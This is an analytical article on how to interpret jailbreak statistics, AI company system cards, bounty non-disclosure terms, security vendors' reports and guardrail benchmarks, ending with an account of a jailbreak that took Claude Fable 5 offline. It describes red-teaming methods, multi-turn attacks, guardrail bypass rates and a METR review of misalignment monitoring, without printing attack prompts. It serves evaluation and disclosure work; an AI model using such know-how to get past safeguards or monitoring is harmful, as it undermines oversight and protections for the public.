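A 90% success rate means only that a judge flagged an answer to 90% of the requests under the test's conditions. If the researchers counted the best of 50 tries and every request was equally vulnerable, each try had about a 4.5% chance of working. If half the requests would have succeeded without a jailbreak, the attack unlocked at most the other half. Security vendors often base headlines on rates like this. A reader who can't find the number of tries, the judge, the requests and the rate without a jailbreak learns almost nothing from the percentage.

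A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do, which was the main point of disagreement over the Fable 5 jailbreak. A single rate doesn't show a trend either. If one paper reports 90% for last year's model and another reports 30% for this year's, the newer model may be more resistant, or the second team may have made fewer attempts.

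## What do AI companies reveal about breaches of their own safeguards?

AI companies can avoid most of the problems that make published attack studies hard to compare. They can run the same attacks on an old model and a new one, score both with the same judge, and record every attempt. Outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish, much of it in system cards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

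OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. For the static test, OpenAI had other AI models write prompts intended to jailbreak earlier GPT models, then measured how many of those prompts Astra refused. For the adaptive test, automated attackers talked to the model over several turns and changed their approach in response to its answers. OpenAI reports the adaptive results for a range of attack budgets. With a budget of 20 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

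That format is more informative than a single success rate because readers can see how much resistance falls as attackers keep trying. But OpenAI ran both tests without the classifiers that protect the released product, so the results describe only the model's own refusals. Someone trying to jailbreak ChatGPT would also have to get past the classifiers.

In a separate announcement about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

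Anthropic reported that outside testers in its bug bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, according to a summary by XOOMAR, a technology blog. Because testing ended without one, the result gives only a lower bound on the time needed to find one. If every hour of testing had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, we could be 95% confident that those testers would need more than about 330 hours on average. The result doesn't measure resistance to narrower jailbreaks, and a reportedly narrow one led the government to restrict the model days after its release.

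The table below sets these results beside an outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's next model, by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

| Test | Measure | Attempts | Tester | Comparison | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, static | Share of attacks refused | A fixed set of prompts | OpenAI | Earlier GPT models | As a percentage |
| GPT-6 Astra, adaptive | Share of cases with no unsafe help in any attempt | A range of budgets | OpenAI | Earlier GPT models | As a percentage |
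| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Share of jailbreaks refused | One set of jailbreaks | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5% got through |
| Claude Fable 5, bug bounty | Universal jailbreaks found | Over 1,000 hours | Outsiders in Anthropic's program | None | None found |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, before release | Share of risky biology requests refused | One benchmark | SecureBio | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 97.9% not refused by an early version without classifiers |

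No two of these rows measure the same thing, so the table can't show whether OpenAI's models or Anthropic's are harder to jailbreak.

Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so test results for one version may not hold for the other.

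Companies sometimes report that a new model is worse at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, less than three months after calling GPT-6 Astra its most robust frontier model. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had seen jailbreak resistance fall and had adjusted when the new models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credited the company with reporting this plainly and described the problem as partly mitigated.

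This is evidence against the prediction that companies hide tests in which a new model does worse than the old one. But one admission doesn't show that companies routinely disclose such results, and OpenAI made it after it had begun to fix the problem. A company can also raise its score again by making the model refuse more requests, which may inconvenience ordinary users without making the model any harder to trick.

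### Why a comparison with the previous model isn't enough

OpenAI's static test favors the new model because the prompts came from attacks aimed at older GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' lower scores are therefore expected.

Suppose two models are equally resistant, and each is vulnerable to 10% of all possible attacks, but not the same 10%. A tester collects 1,000 attacks that worked on the first model and tries them on the second. About 100 work, so the second model looks ten times as resistant even though it is no better. Jain and colleagues saw something similar when they replayed successful attacks on other models and most of the attacks failed.

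OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to train Astra, so that the model wouldn't have practiced against it. That doesn't remove the bias, because the attacker could still have been aimed at older models. The adaptive test is better evidence of improvement, since its attackers could adjust to whichever model they faced and were quite different from the ones used in training.

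The same card also gives results from an internal test and an outside one, though for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 27% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra, only a threefold improvement.

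The difference in the number of attempts explains little of the gap. If every attempt had the same chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would imply success rates of about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, still less than a fourfold improvement. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red for the internal test. Both tests found progress, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's would probably overestimate how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks.

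Comparing each company's new model with its predecessor doesn't show how the companies rank, even if the comparisons are fair. Suppose that, on the same attacks, Company A's failure rate falls from 50% to 25% with its new model, and Company B's falls from 4% to 3%. Company A can announce that it has halved its failures, while Company B can claim only a reduction of a quarter. But Company A's new model still fails about eight times as often as Company B's. If each company uses its own private attacks, the percentages aren't comparable either, because one set may be much harder than the other.

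Readers also can't simply compare the figures in one company's successive cards. OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and test sets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Anthropic's cards have the same problem. Anthropic says in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it updated some of its multi-turn tests to keep up with new threats, and that the model performed comparably overall to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

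OpenAI dropped two of its prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always passed them. That is a good reason to change a test, since such a test can't measure further progress. But if a company doesn't also run the new test on several older models, outsiders no longer have the comparable results they need to see a trend.

The best remedy is for an outsider to give every company's model the same test. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran such a test in July 2026, and the models from Anthropic and OpenAI did far better than those from Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). No one could have worked out that ranking from the companies' comparisons of their new models with their own older ones.

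### Where can an outsider report a jailbreak?

Companies also learn about breaches from outsiders. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how hard it was to report one in August 2026. Both authors have a stake in the subject. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. They want companies to open better reporting channels and eventually to fund a central body that would receive reports. Most of their account concerns published policies, though, so companies could easily correct any errors in it.

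| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty program for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic | A similar bounty program, and an open channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The bounty program requires acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement; the open channel requires neither |
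| Google | Feedback and legal complaint forms inside its products | No promise of action |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability program, which excludes jailbreaks | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI | An email address for safety problems | No assurance of a personal reply |

Google has argued that a disclosure program is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. They tried Google's alternatives and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but has no way to explain the method that produced it. A developer that receives only the answer may struggle to reproduce or fix the jailbreak.

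It is less clear what Meta accepts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies, praises Meta for bug bounties that cover "catastrophic risk factors". Meta may reward reports of some dangerous behavior while excluding jailbreaks, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of several harmful answers, among them redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The company may have read the report and quietly fixed the problem, but neither the person who found the jailbreak nor the public could tell.

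### What the bounty agreements forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic run programs that pay for successful reports and give participants a way to reach someone who can fix the problem. In exchange, participants give up the right to talk about what they found. Anthropic forbids them to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the program without its express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

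Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in older computer security practice, a researcher who reported a software flaw would usually agree to keep it secret for a few months while the company fixed it, and could meanwhile tell other affected companies in private. The AI agreements, by contrast, set no end date for secrecy, and they don't clearly allow a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models to warn the others.

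Suppose a company runs five bounty programs and participants find a universal jailbreak in two of them. The company can choose to announce only the three in which none was found, and participants in the other two can't correct the impression that the safeguards have never failed. Readers should therefore be cautious about a bounty program with no successful attacks unless the company has committed to publishing the results of all its programs.

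The agreements allow a company to stay silent but don't require it to. Cunningham and colleagues' paper on Anthropic's safeguards, for instance, includes the universal jailbreaks that paid testers found. A non-disclosure agreement is therefore a reason to doubt that the record is complete, but not evidence that a particular company is hiding something.

The nondisclosure agreements may also change who takes part. When OpenAI launched a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the terms. One said the work matched their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Nobody knows how many skilled attackers stay away. If those who stay away are better on average than those who sign, a bounty program will overestimate how long it takes to find a jailbreak.

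### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

The companies grade the reports they receive, often using criteria they don't publish. Grading a report as minor saves money and embarrassment for a company that pays for reports of serious flaws and advertises how few it has. FAR.AI submits reports and has personal contacts at many of the companies. Gleave says the companies listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

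The people who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, because a more serious finding brings them more money and attention. Both sides had a stake in the public argument over a hacker's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, which SecurityWeek covered. A company may be right to downgrade a report, since many apparent jailbreaks yield answers that are wrong or easy to find elsewhere. But outsiders can't tell whether the decision was sound or just convenient for the company unless they can see the criteria and some examples.

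This affects the numbers in system cards as well. "No universal jailbreaks" means that nobody submitted a report that the company accepted as universal.

### Reasons to stay silent

The most obvious motive is reputation. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Reputation explains some of the terms better than public safety does. For example, Anthropic's agreement still covers a jailbreak after the company has fixed it, when it no longer threatens the company's own users.

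That rule is partly defensible. A jailbreak that no longer works on one company's model may still work on another's, so publishing the full method could be dangerous. This justifies keeping the method secret, but not the result. It is also a strong reason to let the researcher tell the other companies.

Jailbreaks endanger the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attacks. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing information privately, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to do so. This might make all their models safer, but it would add nothing to the public record unless the forum published figures on what its members share.

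Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from even acknowledging a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks could "later help plaintiffs establish negligence". As evidence that companies worry about lawsuits, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support after public criticism.

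This explains why a company might prefer not to have a file of known jailbreaks, but it is weak evidence about why any particular report went unanswered. An ignored email is still on record, and a jury might be harsher on a company that received a warning and did nothing. A simpler explanation for SpaceXAI may be that nobody had the job of replying, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

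Competition can also keep research private. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company doesn't block papers on security flaws, but publishes them after giving the affected developer time to fix the flaws.

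According to the employee's account, which is anonymous and disputed, companies avoid embarrassing each other as well as themselves. If this is true, fewer jailbreaks will become public, even when a well-funded and skilled rival finds them.

### When companies publish their failures

The clearest counterexample is Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, after which the company reported that a participant had found a universal jailbreak. Because the challenge was open to anyone and the winners knew they had won, Anthropic couldn't easily hide the result. Grossman and Milgrom's argument about disclosure applies well here, because outsiders would take silence after a public contest as an admission that the safeguards had failed, while few would notice silence after a private one.

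A company that holds a public challenge still chooses which version of its safeguards to expose and when to stop. Companies that expect to do badly are unlikely to hold one, so the results probably come from safeguards that are better than average.

Companies can also let a competitor look for weaknesses. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. Each company had an obvious reason to publish its rival's faults, but had also agreed to let the rival test its own models. Because each ran its tests on both companies' models, readers could compare them directly, which they can't do when a company tests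 only its own.

Outside testers sometimes find problems early enough for a company to fix them before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help evading the checks DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's biology classifiers turned off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%.

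SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI on October 30. By November 6 it had received a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Versions with the full safeguards blocked every request throughout. SecureBio was measuring refusals, not jailbreaks, but the result matters for jailbreaks because someone who gets past the classifiers faces only the model's own refusals.

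SecureBio published its own account of the episode on December 2, including the original failure, and says it controlled its methods. This serves the public record better than letting the developer decide what to publish. But outsiders still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, which gives testers who want access to the next one some reason to be tactful in what they publish.

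### How different is the private evidence?

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company publishes with what it knows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend, and it might do so without any malicious user. The review therefore concerned misalignment and the monitoring meant to catch it, not jailbreaks.

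In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

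The public and private evidence differed in the way that selective publication would predict. But this is a single case, and systems that monitor for misaligned models may be better or worse than those that monitor for jailbreaks. Anthropic deserves some credit, because METR could report the gap only after seeing material that most companies would have kept private.

### Grading companies from the outside

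The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded AI companies in its Summer 2026 index using public documents and survey answers. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts in AI research and governance graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall | Answered the survey |
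|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | D- | D | F | No |

These grades do not measure jailbreak resistance. The closest area, risk assessment, has six indicators. One covers bug bounties, and the others cover matters such as tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the bounties counted. The evidence also stops on June 3, 2026, six days before the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

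The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies disclose, can't verify most of it, and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that does a lot but discloses little. A company could therefore raise its grade by describing its existing work better.

Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and they had the five highest overall scores. Answering was itself one of the indicators, and the answers gave the experts more good practice to reward, which could explain the pattern. The pattern also fits the idea that companies with something to hide stay silent. The lowest of the five, the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 0.88 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and Alibaba Cloud, the highest-scoring company that didn't answer, scored 0.87.

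## How do security vendors and independent jailbreakers choose what to publicize?

Unlike AI companies, which lose sales when their models look unsafe, security vendors gain them. A vendor that sells protection for chatbots can profit from claiming that AI models are unsafe without extra protection and that its own product provides that protection. A test of the models can support the first claim without providing any evidence that the product works.

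The networking and security company Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that includes guardrails, or filters, for chatbots. In a sales presentation, Cisco (2025) put "Model security is inconsistent" next to a pitch for its guardrails. In May 2026 its researchers published a study of 15 AI models, and Cisco concluded in a blog post that none of them was safe against a persistent attacker. If so, Cisco argued, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", and it named AI Defense as a product that the findings would inform. But the study didn't test AI Defense, so it provides no evidence that the product would have stopped any of the attacks.

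### Where the 88% comes from

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also made 6,986 attacks, about 466 per model, in 1,456 longer conversations where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
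| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The 88% is the worst result among the 15 models. Attacks in conversations succeeded 16.2% of the time against the median model, and less than 25% of the time against ten of the 15. The report's subtitle, "Collapse Under Iterative Pressure", fairly describes Gemini 3 Pro but not most of the others.

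All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single prompts. An attacker with several turns should do at least as well as an attacker with one, so the two sets of attacks probably differed in difficulty or in how Cisco counted successes. Persistence may therefore not explain all of the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4.

The percentages also measure the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations, and conversations averaged 4.8 attacks each. Attackers succeeded at least once in about 8% of Nova 2 Lite's conversations if its failures all came in the same few, and in about 38% if no conversation had more than one failure.

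Each attack counted as either a success or a failure. Conley and Chang took these verdicts from an existing Cisco dataset without rechecking them, and they don't say how many of them a person had reviewed. Cisco had also chosen some of the prompts because they tended to work. The report acknowledges this and cautions against treating its rates as estimates of how often models fail in real use. The tests also left out the filters that companies add to finished products, so the results don't describe ChatGPT or the Gemini app.

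### How the figure became a claim about biological weapons

On July 25, 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into people who had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons. Two days later, The Next Web published Constantin's article under a headline that linked the 88% to "bioweapon queries". The article described how Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This demonstration seems to have been separate from the May study, but the headline combined the two.

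The headline is wrong. The 88.30% is the attack success rate for one Grok model across many kinds of harmful request, and Grok wasn't one of the three chatbots in the five-turn demonstration. The May report gives no success rate for biological weapons. For most topics, it includes only five conversational attacks per model, so a model's success rate on one of those topics could be 80% or 100%, but not 88%.

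Earlier coverage was more accurate. Cybersecurity Dive and SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) both gave the full range for conversations and for single prompts. By late July the story had become simpler and more alarming. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (2026) had a headline about "bioweapon recipes". CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) repeated the five-turn finding but attributed it only to "researchers", without mentioning that it came from a company that sells guardrails.

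### Do vendors report the models they can't break?

For its report, Cisco ran the same tests on a fixed group of models and published all the results, including low attack success rates for several Claude and GPT models. This partly contradicts the prediction that vendors publish only results that make other companies' models look weak. Cisco also keeps a public leaderboard that covers more models. After an earlier Cisco study of eight models that anyone can download, Cisco executive DJ Sampath told VentureBeat that many had become "a little bit better" at resisting single attacks, though they were still vulnerable to longer ones.

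Cisco describes even its best result, Nova 2 Lite's 7.89%, as a meaningful residual risk. A guardrail vendor is unlikely to describe any realistic result as safe enough.

Another vendor, Mindgard, tests the security of AI systems. Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, reported for the BBC that Mindgard had jailbroken two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot in July. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that the jailbroken models would discuss any topic and volunteer harmful suggestions. Moonshot began an internal review and said it welcomed outside input, which makes the finding more credible. But a single success can't show how many other models Mindgard tried that summer, or how many resisted its attacks.

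None of these vendors reported that a model had withstood every attack. That isn't surprising for Cisco, because even a model that failed only 1% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of resisting all 466 attacks if they were independent. A better test of a vendor's openness is whether it names its targets in advance and then publishes every result. The most favorable result from a business that deals in jailbreaks is probably 0DIN's finding that far fewer of its known jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 than on earlier models.

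Vendors may also do business with the companies they test. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced in November that Cisco's product would use an Anthropic model. Chang also co-wrote the May study, in which Anthropic's models did well. Nothing suggests the deal influenced the study, which came out more than five months earlier, but readers of Cisco's next comparison should know about the deal.

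### Do guardrails work as advertised?

A buyer needs to know how many attacks a guardrail misses and how often it blocks harmless messages.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) points out that the security company Lakera advertises a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 0.2% based on its own internal benchmark. Goehausen and Sousa also have a product to promote, a detector called Gate, which they tested on 12,111 prompts from 16 public collections. Gate's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was about 98.6%.

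That score is less impressive than it looks. If a fraction p of the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags every prompt has an F1 score of

2p / (1 + p).

Goehausen and Sousa report that this would be 84.4% on their data, so about 73% of the prompts were attacks. Attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack and a guardrail catches 95% of attacks. If it also flags 1% of harmless messages, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real, and if it flags 0.1% of them, about half would be.

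To their credit, Goehausen and Sousa used one alarm setting for every collection instead of tuning it to each, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. They treat the scores competitors report for their own products as upper bounds on performance. Gate's score is best treated as an upper bound too, especially since the paper doesn't explain how the detector works.

Independent test results are less flattering. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 guardrail set-ups against nine kinds of attack. The guardrails were openly published, some by companies such as Meta, rather than closed commercial products. The table shows average results for some of them protecting a small Llama 3 model.

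| Guardrail | Attacks the guardrail let through | Attacks that succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 49.0% | 30.3% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 42.5% | 16.0% |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 28.0% | 13.5% |

An attack succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own refusals. A vendor could truthfully say that 77% of attacks fail when Llama Guard checks the prompts, and leave out that 76% fail without it. With SmoothLLM, attacks succeeded more often than with no guardrail.

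Rankings can also mislead. Wang and colleagues combined security, speed, memory use and false alarms into one score, and Prompt Guard ranked first even though it let through most of the attacks. It is fast, uses little memory and rarely blocks harmless messages, which may suit some customers, but calling it the "top-ranked guardrail" would overstate its security.

Guardrails did worst against attacks spread over several turns, the kind Cisco cites as a reason to buy protection. One adaptive attack of this type succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail and more than 90% of the time with 11 of the 13 set-ups. The best set-up reduced the success rate to 64%. A vendor therefore can't assume that a guardrail will fix the problem it found in the models, though these results don't show that AI Defense would fail.

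False alarms were also common. SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of harmless prompts chosen because they look suspicious. On ordinary harmless prompts, the highest rate for any guardrail was 8.3%. *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guardrail models, found that Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. PolyGuard-8B was better balanced, but still missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.1% of safe ones. These rates are far above Lakera's advertised figure, but they come from different products and difficult prompts, so they don't disprove it.

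The most useful newer test for buyers is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compares 28 systems from 17 providers, including Lakera's. *BELLS-O* says existing benchmarks are often biased toward vendors. It received a grant from the UK AI Security Institute and declares no competing interests.

They found that the best specialized products caught about 95% of ordinary harmful content, with false-alarm rates of 2% or less. This roughly matched the performance of general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 used as filters, at about a tenth of the cost. The general-purpose models were better at detecting jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms, but cost 10 to 50 times as much. The specialized products therefore seem good value for ordinary moderation, but not the strongest option against jailbreaks.

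This result is better than an earlier one from the same research program. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that specialized products all did relatively poorly, and noted that outsiders had almost never tested them. The products may have improved since then, but the tests also changed.

Some commercial services are hard to test thoroughly. *Poly-Guard* (2025) included Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail among 19 guardrails. But many such services give only a verdict, not a score, so outsiders can't work out how many more attacks a product would catch if it tolerated more false alarms.

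### Lessons from older security reports

Security companies were publishing alarming numbers long before chatbots. In *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), Herley and a Microsoft colleague, Dinei Florêncio, examined how surveys estimate losses from online crime. A few victims account for most of the losses, so a survey's total can depend on one or two unchecked answers. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. Understated answers don't cancel out exaggerated ones, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

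Two models also raise Cisco's average. The average success rate in conversations was 27.5% across the 15 models, but it falls to 19.3% without Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning off) and Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is limited, though, because Cisco measured each model directly instead of extrapolating to a population, and its scoring can err in either direction. Other researchers can also repeat an attack on a model, but they usually can't check a stranger's memory of a theft.

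A second study, *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2020) by Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, examined which threats vendors leave out, using 629 reports that commercial security firms published between 2009 and 2019. Only 82, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society, such as spying on activists or journalists, and only 22 made it their main subject. The researchers argue that firms concentrate on threats to customers who can pay, so their reports serve partly as advertising. Deibert has an interest in the topic because he directs the Citizen Lab, a university group that investigates attacks on civil society, but other researchers can check the counts against the reports.

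AI security vendors probably have a similar bias toward their customers' worries. The topics in Cisco's report include profanity, branded content and attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, which can embarrass a business or cost it money. A vendor has less reason to study jailbreaks that mainly hurt people who will never buy its product. Biological weapons are an exception, perhaps because they attract so much press coverage. Nobody seems to have counted the topics of AI vendors' reports as Maschmeyer and colleagues did for older threats, so the size of any bias is unknown.

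### When to believe a vendor

A vendor's commercial motive is a reason to ask what it left out, but it doesn't determine whether the published numbers are right. Academics and AI companies have motives too. Vendors have the staff and money to run tests that few universities could afford, and a developer that thinks a result is wrong has good reason to dispute it.

In July 2026, FAR.AI independently tested newer models with different methods and, like Cisco, found that those from xAI and Google were much easier to jailbreak than those from Anthropic and OpenAI. This agreement makes it unlikely that Cisco's choice of prompts produced its ranking of these four companies, but it doesn't confirm any of Cisco's percentages.

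The table lists what a reader needs to know to check a vendor's report, and what Cisco's May report provides.

| Detail | Cisco's report |
|---|---|
| Exact models and settings | Given, including Grok with reasoning on and off |
| Whether added filters were on | Given: they were off |
| How the vendor chose the requests | Described in general terms; partly for their high success rates |
| Number of attempts | Given, but the rates count attacks, not conversations |
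| How the vendor scored the answers | Success or failure; the share reviewed by people isn't given |
| Results for models that did well | Given |
| Results with the vendor's product switched on | Not tested |
| False alarms on harmless requests | Not tested |

Cisco's report does fairly well on the rows about the models. The last two rows are the ones that matter for the claim that customers need Cisco's product.

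### Why failed jailbreaks rarely become posts

Independent jailbreakers usually have no product to sell, but breaking a famous new model brings attention, especially on release day, and attention can lead to paid work. Bounty programs pay directly. Some jailbreakers, such as Pliny the Liberator, object to the restrictions on principle. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) drew on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models and found that their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm the models might do.

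Failed attempts earn almost none of these rewards. A post about six hours of refusals is dull, and readers can't tell whether the model was strong or the attacker was unskilled. The attacker may also put off posting in the hope of succeeding the next day.

Posts about successful jailbreaks can give the impression that models aren't getting harder to break even when they are. Suppose 200 people each spend an evening attacking a new model, and each has a 2% chance of success. There is a 98% chance that at least one will have a jailbreak to announce. Suppose the next model is ten times as hard to break, which lowers each person's chance to 0.2%, but 2,000 people try. The chance of an announcement is still 98%. Someone who follows only the announcements would probably see two models broken on their first evening and no sign of the tenfold improvement.

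Successful jailbreaks can also stay private, either because a bounty program's non-disclosure agreement covers them or because people want to keep using a method that the developer could block once it was posted. Some jailbreakers announce that they have broken a model but withhold the method, which protects the public but prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

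## What changed after a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Before June 2026, an AI company that learned of a jailbreak worried mainly about misuse, embarrassment and the work of fixing it. That month the US government responded to a jailbreak report about Claude Fable 5 by restricting who could use the model, and Anthropic took it offline for almost three weeks.

### From release to suspension

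Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, tested Fable 5 and found a way to get security information that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models were a concern.

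On June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 that evening required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone. President Trump personally authorized the restriction, according to Quartz (2026).

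Talks in Washington reached an impasse on June 16. Ten days later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### The government's account

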